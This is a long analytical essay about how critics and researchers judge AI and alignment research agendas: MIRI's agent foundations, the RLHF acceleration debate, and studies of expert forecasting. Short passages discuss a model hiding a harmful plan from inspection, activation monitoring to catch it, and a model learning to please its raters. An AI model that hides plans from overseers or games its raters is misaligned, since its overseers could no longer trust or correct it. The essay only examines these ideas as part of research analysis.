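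Judgements of Dreyfus have depended partly on when people made them. In *Embedded or embodied?*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1996) accepted his arguments and predictions but found three essential faults in the book. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess the following year. More recently, Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* complains that people who rediscover Dreyfus write as if the truth had been there all along. The complaint is reasonable, because the systems that support his doubts about rules also do things he said would require a new sort of computer.

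He doesn't seem to have persuaded many of the people he criticised. Most of the field turned to neural networks in the 2010s, after the networks began to outperform other methods on practical tasks such as recognising the contents of photographs.

### Which assumptions can researchers give up?

Minsky and Papert had a valid proof, but readers applied it to machines that did not meet its premises. Dreyfus's claim about rules was largely correct, but he had no proof, and his opponents could dismiss the claim by attacking his tone and his mistakes about details. Someone who trusted critics according to their rigour would have been wrong about both research agendas.

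A better way to assess such a claim is to list its assumptions and ask which of them the researchers could drop without abandoning their goal. Rosenblatt could give up the single layer because he had never wanted to stop there, but Newell and Simon couldn't give up explicit symbols so easily, because symbols were their agenda. In a 1988 essay published alongside Papert's, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two rival schools. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used statistics and took learning as its model. Symbolic researchers who answered Hubert Dreyfus by switching to trained networks would have been joining the other school.

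Critics sometimes identify how their own objections could be avoided. Minsky and Papert mentioned networks with more layers, and Dreyfus made an exception for computers that resembled the brain. Both ideas were close to the kind of system that eventually worked.

The same check applies to Hubinger's factory robot, which has no plan for the jungle that anyone could find by looking inside it. That argument depends on researchers inspecting a model before it has any occasion to misbehave. They could instead monitor the model's activations whenever it runs, which would still be interpretability. They would then have to catch a bad plan after it forms and before the model acts on it. That may be very hard, but the robot example doesn't show that it is impossible.

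Even when an assumption can be dropped, researchers may take a long time to learn how to work without it. Widrow knew in 1962 that he needed more layers, but no method of training them was widely used until 1986. He was probably right to work on antennas in the meantime. Of the five verdicts, "impossible" was wrong about neural networks, but "too slow" would have been correct for anyone who needed results by 1980. Their recovery after about 25 years is therefore little reassurance to alignment researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

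Two famous cases also don't show how often critics are wrong. Suppose critics dismiss 100 research agendas and are right about 95 of them. Historians will mostly write about the other five, because an agenda that recovers makes a better story than one that doesn't. Their readers could easily conclude that critics are nearly always wrong. Some of this selection has already happened in the perceptron story. Minsky and Papert thought that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with Rosenblatt's idea, but Olazaran's account of the crisis follows three.

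## Agent foundations and RLHF: researchers judging their own finished work

Bernard Widrow saw for himself that his search for a way to train several layers of a neural network had stalled. Some alignment researchers have judged their own work similarly. MIRI, which helped found the field, concluded that its technical research would not succeed in time. The people who developed RLHF, the training method behind modern chatbots, face a harsher charge from some colleagues, who think the method worked very well and made the world more dangerous.

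### MIRI's verdict on its own research

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, recalls that around 2013 MIRI planned to build its own self-improving AI with friendly goals, using a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. That plan required working out the theory first. In 2015 Soares described the research as a search for what people still could not solve if the problem were far simpler.

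One finished result gives an idea of the work. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The programs can read each other's code, and each follows the same rule: cooperate if you can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise betray. It looks as if each would wait for the other to commit. Let A mean that the first program cooperates and B that the second does, and write □ for "there is a proof that". The rule gives

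A if and only if □B, and B if and only if □A.

By Löb's theorem, from 1955, anyone who can prove that □P implies P can also prove P. Let P be "both cooperate". A proof of P would also prove that each program cooperates, and by the rule both would then cooperate. This proves that □P implies P, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of P. Both programs find it and cooperate.

This is rigorous and surprising, but it assumes programs that can read each other completely and search for proofs as long as they need to. Nobody can do anything like that with a language model.

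In 2017 MIRI started some new research directions and kept most of the work secret, fearing that it would help others build more powerful AI. In December 2020 it told supporters that these projects, which had excited its leaders most, had made limited progress and that they were looking for more promising paths. Outsiders couldn't check this verdict because they hadn't seen the research.

By 2022 Soares had lowered his estimate of the benefits of his own alignment research too. For most of the previous five years, he had thought that doing this research was a better use of his time than writing up many of his beliefs. He explained the change when he published his account of trying and failing to persuade people.

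In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, but the reaction to ChatGPT suggested that the public and governments might now listen. That June it parted ways with its agent foundations team, explaining that as AI advanced, Yudkowsky and Soares had become more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time.

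These statements all amount to a verdict of "too slow". MIRI did not report that its theorems were wrong or that a theory of agency would not help. Someone who expects dangerous AI in forty years could accept everything MIRI reported and still fund the research. The verdict came from the organisation's leaders, and some of the researchers continued the work. Ngo (2026), discussing his post *What just happened?*, counted Scott Garrabrant, a former member of the team, among a few people making very important progress on agent foundations.

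### What one team's defeat proves

Vanessa Kosoy had objected in the 2024 thread to treating MIRI's defeat as proof against the whole approach. She blamed part of the failure on MIRI itself, which she thought had become something of an echo chamber, paid too little attention to earlier research and organised itself badly. She also said she was indebted to MIRI for its past support.

How much a team's failure should count against its approach depends on how likely the team was to succeed if the approach was workable. Suppose an approach has a 50 percent chance of being workable, and a team using a workable approach has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in the time available. After the team fails, the chance that the approach is workable falls to 0.4/0.9, or 44 percent. If the team's chance of succeeding had been 60 percent, the chance that the approach is workable would fall to 0.2/0.7, or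 29 percent.

So if Kosoy's criticisms of MIRI are fair, they are also a defence of agent foundations. But supporters of any failed agenda can blame the team, and this defence would be more convincing if another group had succeeded where MIRI failed.

Kosoy also noticed that MIRI's pessimism made MIRI easy to ignore. People could tell themselves that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong. That can be a sensible way to choose a project, since only some projects have a chance of mattering, but it is a bad way to form a belief about alignment. Someone who assumes that MIRI is wrong in order to choose a project may easily end up believing it.

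### Fun mathematics, or the next Newton

In 2026 Ngo published a multi-part retrospective of the alignment field that praised MIRI's mathematical results, including the one on cooperating programs. An early contributor, whom the paper on those programs credits for its main result, disagreed. The contributor didn't think agent foundations had much connection to aligning the AI systems people are building now, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. The contributor left it to others to decide whether the field deserved money or prestige.

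The remark gives up every claim that the work reduced risk, from solving alignment down to training people. But the contributor still loved doing it, and so didn't have to stop.

Leo Gao agreed with Ngo that most current safety work was terrible, but didn't see why agent foundations was any better. He thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory would need absurdly simplified assumptions. Even studying human intelligence more closely seemed more obviously relevant to him than agent foundations.

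Ngo answered that people would have said the same before Newton, Darwin and Turing. He argued that the greatest theories are so simple that almost nobody can imagine beforehand how much they will explain. When a subject looks messy, it is hard to tell from the outside whether it really is messy or we just don't understand it yet. Another commenter added that only a few people had ever seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence, while enormous effort had gone into deep learning.

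This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a theory is impossible. It doesn't show that one is likely, because we remember Newton and Darwin and mostly forget the people who looked for a simple theory of their subject and never found one. Ngo allowed that some fields still have no such theory. He expected agent foundations to produce something as powerful as expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, and he cited the field's leading researchers as the people best placed to see a path to it. They probably do see it most clearly, but they also chose to spend their careers on it.

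The early contributor may also have been too modest. A reader of *What just happened?* listed papers that study questions from agent foundations in neural networks. One reports that a language model called Kimi came to favour causal decision theory more after training on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes, so it recommends betraying even an exact copy of oneself. Such experiments give agent foundations some connection to current AI systems, though they don't yet show how to align one.

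If Ngo is right about how powerful the theory could be, it might also help people build more capable AI. One reader asked him for an example of an insight that would help with alignment but not with capabilities. Ngo said he had some intuitions about why conceptual work favoured alignment, but he called this a deep gap he would need to bridge. He argued more modestly that MIRI's old plan had failed gracefully. MIRI had begun by trying to understand agency rather than putting money and computing power into systems it didn't understand, so little had changed in the world when the research stalled.

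### How RLHF works

A language model fresh from its first training only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to turn it into an assistant. People compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one. Researchers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

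1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73 percent of comparisons. The researchers then train the language model to give answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from how it wrote before. A simpler alternative is supervised learning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them.

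Alignment researchers worked on RLHF partly because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't have specified in advance. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike also justified it as a first step toward supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge. Around 2018 each had a proposal for the later steps, such as Irving's debate and Christiano's plan to combine many copies of a trusted AI.

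### The charge that alignment research sped up AI

Ngo argues that the later steps more or less never happened. The first step led to the chatbots at three companies. Ngo had worked at two of those companies, joining DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021.

At OpenAI, John Schulman worked on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. As Ngo remembers it, Schulman argued that a model would be more honest if it could look things up, and this was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembered telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously not a good theory of impact.

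Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model. He then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and DeepMind presented this work as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had doubted that RLHF would work, and said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo points out that Anthropic's researchers first had to build the assistant they were proposing to align.

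He uses "pragmatic alignment" for a way of working in which people in the field accepted arguments from consequences for nearly any project that might make advanced AI go well, and almost never called out anyone who misused such arguments. Some could defend faster algorithms by saying that hardware would limit progress anyway, and others could defend more investment by pointing to some other limit. If safety researchers find reasons to speed up every ingredient of AI progress, nothing is left to limit it.

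In 2023, Christiano defended his own work on RLHF. He argued that it wasn't very important to ChatGPT, which would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, meaning unused potential that someone can later exploit all at once. He expected that people would then have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. For a similar reason, he thought it significantly better for the first transformative systems to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

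Ngo answered the claim about ChatGPT with a result from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that Christiano had worked on. People preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from one with more than 100 times as many parameters, which, as Ngo read the paper, had been trained with supervised learning. He also mentioned the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in 2023, which by his account hadn't had RLHF and said some fairly unhinged things.

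Beth Barnes, who founded METR, objected that the small model had probably learned to please the particular people who judged it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference to his point. When a reader pressed him, he conceded that allowing for it might greatly reduce the factor of 100. He said he was more bothered that Christiano had published such a striking result and then left it out of his defence.

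The complaint was fair, but we can't judge from the omission how important RLHF was. To find out, someone would have had to release two otherwise identical chatbots to the public in 2022, one trained with RLHF and the other by supervised learning, and see whether both caused the same excitement.

Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised an early RLHF paper on training models to summarise text. Yudkowsky was pleased that its researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how much. Ngo called this surprising and said it should noticeably change his view. He moved a bit away from thinking the work had gone badly in a predictable way, and toward thinking it was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

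### Capabilities were easier to advance

Ngo complains more broadly that the field set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and did the opposite. A commenter on an earlier part of his retrospective replied that capabilities were much easier to advance, especially while AI was weak. Drawing attention to the importance of advanced AI will also cause some people to race toward it. The commenter therefore wasn't sure that anyone had made a mistake, because there may have been no feasible alternative with a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities progress.

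This resembles the selection model behind Alice and Bob in Wentworth's postmortem. Suppose researchers sincerely try a hundred ideas for making AI safer, and most of the ideas that work best also make AI more useful. The successes will look like capabilities research even if nobody deceived themselves when choosing what to try.

Some measurements support the idea that alignment and capabilities are hard to separate. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, as its researchers reported in the discussion of *What just happened?*. These included benchmarks for how well a model matches human preferences, which is what RLHF trains. Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, thinks it basically inevitable that progress on alignment will make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most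 visible faults of AI as a product are alignment faults.

Marks also defended starting with RLHF, arguing that if researchers had gone straight to debate and got good results, they wouldn't have known whether the improvement came from debate or just from people's ratings. That's a good reason to test the simple method first. It is less clearly a reason to build a popular product with RLHF, which was no longer only a research decision.

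### What would have happened anyway?

When critics say alignment research did harm, its defenders usually answer that someone else would soon have done the same work. Ngo replies that this other person was often another alignment researcher making the same excuse.

Suppose three companies, each with alignment researchers on the project, would be ready to release a good chatbot in months 0, 3 and 6 respectively. No company without such researchers would be ready until month 36.

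| Who holds back | First chatbot | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first company | Month 3 | 3 months |
| Only the second or only the third | Month 0 | None |
| The first and second | Month 6 | 6 months |
| All three | Month 36 | 36 months |

Together, the three companies brought the chatbot forward by three years, though each can truthfully claim that holding back alone would have delayed it by three months at most. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide responsibility, averages the delay each company adds over every order in which the three might hold back. Their shares are 14.5, 11.5 and 10 months.

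The result depends heavily on the 36, and nobody knows the real figure. Sceptics of Ngo's account mentioned Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many university researchers who would have carried on regardless. If one of them had been ready in month 9, the three companies together would have made only nine months' difference. The only estimate in the discussion came from a commenter who thought the safety community had sped up capabilities by 24 to 48 months at the very most. This guess had no calculation behind it and covered everything the community did, so RLHF would account for only part of the speedup.

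Even if we knew how much sooner advanced AI will arrive, we wouldn't know whether that was bad. A defender of the overhang argument replied to Ngo that the speed of progress at the dangerous stage matters more than the date AI reaches it. Reaching it sooner, when less computing power is available, should slow progress and leave more time to study nearly dangerous systems. Another commenter thought the argument had become less convincing over time. He expected AI to begin improving its own software before the spare computing power ran out, and just as spending on hardware was rising fastest.

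If the work makes AI dangerous 24 months sooner but lengthens the last stage before that by 6 months, researchers gain 6 late months and lose 30 early ones. The gain equals the loss if a late month is worth five early months. If it is worth only three, they lose the equivalent of 12 early months, and if it is worth eight, they gain 18. Nobody has measured how many early months a late month is worth, or shown that the last stage will be any longer.

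It's also easy for researchers to count the benefits and harms of their work differently. One commenter called it a kind of accounting fraud to assume that the good effects wouldn't have happened without the work but the bad effects would have. If another company would have invented RLHF six months later, the inventors of RLHF can't claim much credit for making AI better behaved, and they don't deserve much blame for speeding up AI progress. To claim that their work did much more good than harm, they would need to show that others would have matched the capabilities but not the safety.

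The value of withholding ideas is just as uncertain. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague decided not to write up several ideas that might have made language models more capable, including ways to give them space to think. He says that people get practically no credit for what they don't do, and that the group had trouble finding money and keeping staff for some years. The commenter from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team had once pushed another group, EleutherAI, not to publicise a method of improving a model's answers by having it reason in writing. He no longer knew whether this had made any difference and wasn't sure he would do it again.

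According to Amodei, Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards, so the decision may have affected which company led more than when the race began. One commenter thought this might have been among the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, and asked Ngo whether it had made the world better.

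### The number that would change Marks's mind

Marks was unusually plain for a researcher about which premise a critic would have to prove to make him rethink his career. He follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did, so he agreed that he should change what he does if their work made things worse. He did not agree that it had, and he asked for a more careful analysis of its benefits.

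Ngo declined because he doesn't think anyone can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals. He isn't even confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is confident, though, that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power.

But that claim needs a counterfactual too. One commenter found parts of the charge plausible but thought it implausible that alignment would be in a better state, at any given level of capability, if the safety community had never existed. By that comparison, the community did advance alignment relative to capabilities. It looks much worse compared with a community whose members had all refused to work on capabilities, and Ngo has to explain why this second comparison is the right one.

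He also proposed treating any appeal to such counterfactuals as a rationalisation by default, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by publicly criticising an employer. He wants to make self-serving arguments harder to use. But someone who worked on RLHF and honestly thinks it made little difference can only say so by appealing to a counterfactual, and would be in the same position as Carol, whose every defence counted as evidence of her flinch. Another commenter preferred a community where people earnestly try to work out what would have happened, even though some will inevitably deceive themselves.

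### What made self-criticism possible

New evidence clearly had some effect. MIRI could see that its research was slow and that AI was advancing quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the danger of an overhang. Ngo changed his mind about Altman after hearing that he planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would supply more of the computing power Altman had claimed to be worried about. Ngo now thinks he had avoided considering that he could no longer take Altman at his word.

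Ngo also changed his mind more readily in response to particular facts than to general objections. Besides conceding points about Yudkowsky and InstructGPT, he withdrew his accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on scaling. Readers had shown him that OpenAI delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo kept his main conclusion, which none of these facts could have refuted.

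Most of the self-critics had also found something else to do. MIRI's leaders could turn to policy and keep their central belief that alignment is very hard, which their own failure seemed to confirm. Irving moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute, explaining that he had found the arguments for safety work at AI companies correct in many cases but "uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo doubts that his younger self could have changed without seeing prestigious institutions fail at close range and having a good deal of money, but he knows people who left the field with neither.

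This fits Anna Salamon's view that people can admit an unwelcome fact more easily once it no longer threatens everything else. It could also be a selection effect, since the people who left and could then speak may have been the ones who had already lost faith. Someone who still works at a company has reasons to keep doubts private, and Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there.

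Researchers didn't all reach the same verdict on their work after time had passed. Christiano had been away from OpenAI for about two years when he defended his work on RLHF. A critic may say he was still protecting it, but he may also have judged it fairly and concluded that it was a good idea. He could find fault with his earlier views, and in 2026 he admitted that he had undervalued scientific understanding of AI.

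The early contributor to agent foundations seems to have had the least at stake, because someone who does mathematics for pleasure can enjoy it even if it doesn't help save the world. For Marks, a similar conclusion about scalable oversight would mean changing jobs. We should expect him to want better evidence before accepting it, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Self-criticism can also bring rewards. One commenter told Ngo that his attacks on the field had probably earned him more respect than he had at OpenAI, and that he too might therefore be following his incentives. Ngo had already conceded that people should be more sceptical of him because his money and prestige came from OpenAI. He also admitted that he had once downvoted a post by Adam Shimi, probably because he feared the community would alienate the company.

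Ngo's proposed remedy is for researchers to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to acknowledge publicly when events disprove them. In his example, if Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic intended not to advance capabilities, others could have held him to it when the company began to do so. Ngo has applied a little of this to himself. In 2026 he felt he was making enough progress on agent foundations to make it his main focus for the next year, and he promised to re-evaluate if he hadn't made significant progress by the end of the year, though he didn't say what would count as significant.

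## How well researchers judge research, their own included

When Ngo re-evaluates his work on agent foundations at the end of the year, he will have to trust his own judgement of research. Wentworth did the same when he called four lines of work basically useless, while the commenter who challenged him trusted other people's judgement, saying that smart researchers would have noticed if their work couldn't help. Nobody can yet check those judgements against a superhuman AI. But in neighbouring fields, forecasts about research can turn out wrong within months, and several studies have counted how often they do.

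### Ideas before and after someone tries them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experts to carry out research ideas that other experts had already rated. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for instance to make them safer or less biased. Human specialists had written 19 of them and an AI system 24. Each researcher received one idea at random from topics they knew, worked on it for 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the method itself. 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

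The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the work. The correlation measures how well an idea's earlier score predicted its later one, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Human ideas | Correlation | AI ideas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 → 3.9 | −0.32 |
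| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 → 3.4 | −0.09 |

The correlations for the human ideas are close to zero, so the first reviewers had almost no idea which of those ideas would be effective. They did know roughly how effective such ideas are as a group, since the averages hardly changed except in the overall score. But that is little use to someone deciding which agenda to join, who needs to know which particular ideas will be effective.

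The correlations are rough estimates. With only 19 human ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one from about −0.3 to 0.6. Reviewers also disagree, and this noise pulls any correlation toward zero. If half of the variation in each set of scores came from who reviewed the idea, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2. So the study gives no sign that these experts could rank ideas, but it doesn't prove that experts can't.

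The result is clearer for the AI ideas, which reviewers had rated significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After the work was done, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further and ended up lower than the human ideas' on every measure, although that final difference could be chance when each idea is counted once. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current systems can propose. It is better evidence about the reviewers, who liked something in those proposals that the finished projects didn't have.

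Part of the explanation is that the first reviewers often took success for granted. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The later reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and how much computing the methods needed, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. In six cases the AI had proposed an expensive study with human judges and the researcher used an automatic one instead, but excluding those cases did not change the result.

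When asked whether an alignment agenda will help, people can easily make the same substitution and answer how much it would help if it worked. Soares kept the two questions separate when he praised the goal of natural abstractions but not its chances of success.

A hundred hours of work on a prompting method is very different from an agenda, which people pursue for years and change when something fails. Si and colleagues deliberately forbade changes to the method, so a weak idea got no credit if it would have led its researcher to a better one. The study is therefore evidence about whether experts can foresee that a particular project will work, but hardly any evidence about whether they can foresee that it will lead to something better.

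### Picking the better of two ideas

Reviewers' scores are opinions, even when the work is finished. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a more objective measure. They collected pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, a question that random guessing would get right half the time.

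The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. Most of the experts had published on their topic. The researchers also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search the earlier literature.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
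| Trained language model | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was no more accurate than a coin toss. The best experts' score of 60 percent is no evidence that any of the experts could do the task, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their results on these same pairs, which rewards luck. Each topic had nine pairs on average, and if five people toss coins for nine pairs, the luckiest of them will get about 69 percent right on average.

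The experts didn't agree much with each other either. An expert sided with the majority 75 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would each be in the majority about 69 percent of the time, since they would split 3–2 in 20 cases out of 32, 4–1 in 10 and 5–0 in 2. The experts mostly seem to have been guessing, and they spent only nine minutes on each pair.

The trained model got seven more of these 45 pairs right than the experts did, and random guessing would match or beat its score of 29 about 4 percent of the time. It did much better on the full test set, getting 77 percent of 1,585 pairs right, while untrained models did no better than chance. So the descriptions of the ideas seem to contain information about which will work, and the experts weren't using it. They may have focused on the wrong features, since they often chose wrongly when the more mathematical method was the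 worse one. The full set may also have been easier, because the model did worse on the experts' 45 pairs.

The published pairs leave out most ideas that failed, because few people write papers about those. So the team also tested the model on 33 unpublished projects from the study of prompting ideas, where it had to predict whether each new method beat its baseline. It was right on 21 of them (63.6 percent), and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

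*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) studies the same task with much smaller models (8 billion parameters) and pairs from public leaderboards. If such models become reliable, they could save a laboratory many wasted experiments. An interpretability team might ask one whether a probe or a sparse autoencoder will detect harmful requests better, instead of testing both.

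The hardest disputes in alignment, though, are about whether research is relevant. Alignment was one of the experts' five topics, but they still had to predict which method would score higher. Someone could forecast every benchmark correctly and have no view on whether Bensinger was right to question the relevance of the work on image classifiers. Still, if experts can't foresee the results of short experiments in their own subject, it is hard to believe that their unaided sense of what will matter in ten years is much better. That doubt applies equally to Wentworth's sense that a line of work leads nowhere and to anyone's more hopeful view of it.

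### What authors expect of their own papers

The experts in these studies were judging strangers' ideas. The largest body of evidence on how people judge their own comes from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked everyone who submitted a paper in 2021 how likely the conference was to accept it, and reminded them that it had accepted about 21 percent of submissions in recent years.

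The median prediction was a 70 percent chance of acceptance, and the conference accepted 25.8 percent of papers. Predictions of 35 percent or less were about right. Above that, higher predictions didn't go with higher acceptance rates, so authors who were nearly certain their paper would be accepted did no better than those who gave theirs a 50 percent chance.

More experienced authors predicted only slightly better. Rastogi and colleagues scored each prediction by squaring its distance from the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. Authors senior enough to oversee the reviewing of other papers averaged 0.33, and those who were ordinary reviewers averaged 0.36. Someone who answered 25 percent every time, without knowing anything about the papers, would have scored about 0.19.

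Some of this is probably wishful thinking, but the 70 percent figure may have other causes. About a quarter of the possible answers came in, and authors who feared that reviewers might see their answers had a reason to exaggerate. An author also knows her paper better than a reviewer who reads it in an afternoon, so she may be right that it is good but overestimate the chance that reviewers will notice.

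Researchers can overrate their own agenda without wishful thinking, because those who rate it highly are more likely to work on it. Suppose 100 researchers estimate how valuable an agenda is. Its true value is 50, and their estimates are spread evenly from 30 to 70, so they are right on average. The 25 who put it above 60 go to work on it. Their average estimate is 65, so a survey of the agenda's researchers would find that they overrate it by 30 percent. The people who underrate it are working on other things. Selection alone can't excuse the NeurIPS authors, who knew the acceptance rate and could have used it to correct their estimates, but nobody can give alignment researchers a comparable figure.

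Authors did better when they compared their own papers with each other. Rastogi and colleagues asked people who had submitted several papers to rank them by scientific contribution. Co-authors who had ranked the same pair of joint papers disagreed 32 percent of the time. When the conference accepted one paper of a pair and rejected the other, the author's ranking disagreed with the decision 34 percent of the time. Random guessing would produce 50 percent disagreement in both cases.

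If one paper of each pair is better, and each co-author independently picks it with probability *p*, they will disagree in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases, which is 32 percent when *p* is 0.8. If authors are right 80 percent of the time and disagree with the conference 34 percent of the time, the conference is right about 77 percent of the time. On these assumptions, authors rank their own work about as well as the reviewers do. But co-authors share information and tastes, so their errors probably aren't independent, and 80 percent is probably too high. Rastogi and colleagues doubt that papers have an objective order at all, because co-authors know their papers so well and still can't agree on one.

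A researcher's claim that her work is valuable deserves less trust than her claim that one of her projects is more valuable than another. Wentworth reports that people hold on to the belief that "my research is high value", which is the kind of judgement that authors get badly wrong. A critic might learn more by asking a researcher which of her last five projects did the most to reduce risk, and why.

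Acceptance or rejection is, in any case, only weak evidence of a paper's value. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) concerns an experiment at the same conference, in which the organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Rastogi and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on 23 percent of them. Two committees that each accepted 25.8 percent of papers at random would have disagreed on 38 percent. If both committees accepted papers at the usual rate, each would have rejected nearly half of what the other accepted (11.5 out of 25.8).

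After reading their reviews, about half of the researchers who answered the survey said their opinion of their own paper had changed. Even among those whose papers the conference went on to reject, more than 30 percent said it had gone up. Only 12 percent responded, and some researchers with bad reviews had already withdrawn their papers, so the most discouraged people are probably missing. Still, a critic can't assume that a researcher who reads and understands a negative verdict on her work will think less of the work.

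### Doubts that stay private

Researchers sometimes lose faith in their own work. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to say publicly which of their published findings they no longer believed. The project accepted only cases where the researcher took responsibility for the error, and received statements about 13 studies.

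One came from Richard Lucas, who had studied what kinds of situation extraverts enjoy. His team had left out some participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. Years later, he still finds that explanation compelling, but he admits that the team would never have looked for signs of misunderstanding if the results had turned out as they wanted. Each step was defensible, but the team was biased in choosing which results to check, which is the double standard that Gilovich described.

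Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine lost confidence much faster. A colleague who wanted to use their data and code for a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model. After a couple of days of work, Jones and DeBruine agreed, found that their main effect was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper. Their critic had read the work closely and could point to the line that was wrong. This fits the claim in the 2024 thread that researchers listen to critics like this, though an error in a statistical model is far easier to demonstrate than a wrong theory of impact.

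Since 13 statements say nothing about how common such doubts are, Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey. Of 316 researchers, 44 percent had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14 percent weren't sure. In only 17 percent of the reported cases was this on public record. The others gave several reasons for their silence:

| Reason for not saying so publicly | Share |
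|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to say it | 25% |
| Unsure how to explain it | 25% |
| Worried how others would see it | 24% |

The team advertised the survey on social media and on mailing lists for scientists, including some lists about research methods, so it may have attracted people who already worried about such errors. The 44 percent could therefore be too high for researchers in general. The gap between private doubt and public admission seems less likely to depend on who answered.

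Critics who judge by researchers' public statements will therefore overestimate how much researchers resist. Suppose an argument leads 40 out of 100 people to stop believing in their agenda, and 17 percent of those 40 say so publicly. A critic will count about seven people who changed their minds and conclude that the other 93 did not, when the true number is 60. The gap could be wider in alignment, where a researcher who works for a company may also risk her job by speaking up.

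Losing confidence in a finding is less serious than losing confidence in an agenda. Lucas could give up one result about extraverts and remain a personality psychologist. Most respondents who had doubts traced them to mistakes or questionable practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. Researchers can admit such problems without doubting the purpose of their research. For example, a researcher could correct every error in her papers on debate between AI systems without ever asking whether debate would help with a superhuman AI.

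### How far new evidence moves people

When researchers stay silent, it is hard to tell from outside whether they respond to evidence. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) surveyed 1,096 psychologists before and after several large projects in which many laboratories repeated well-known experiments. Participants first read summaries of the original studies and estimated how likely each effect was to be real and more than trivially small. Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid then compared the change in each person's estimates with the change Bayes' rule required, given their starting belief and the strength of the new evidence.

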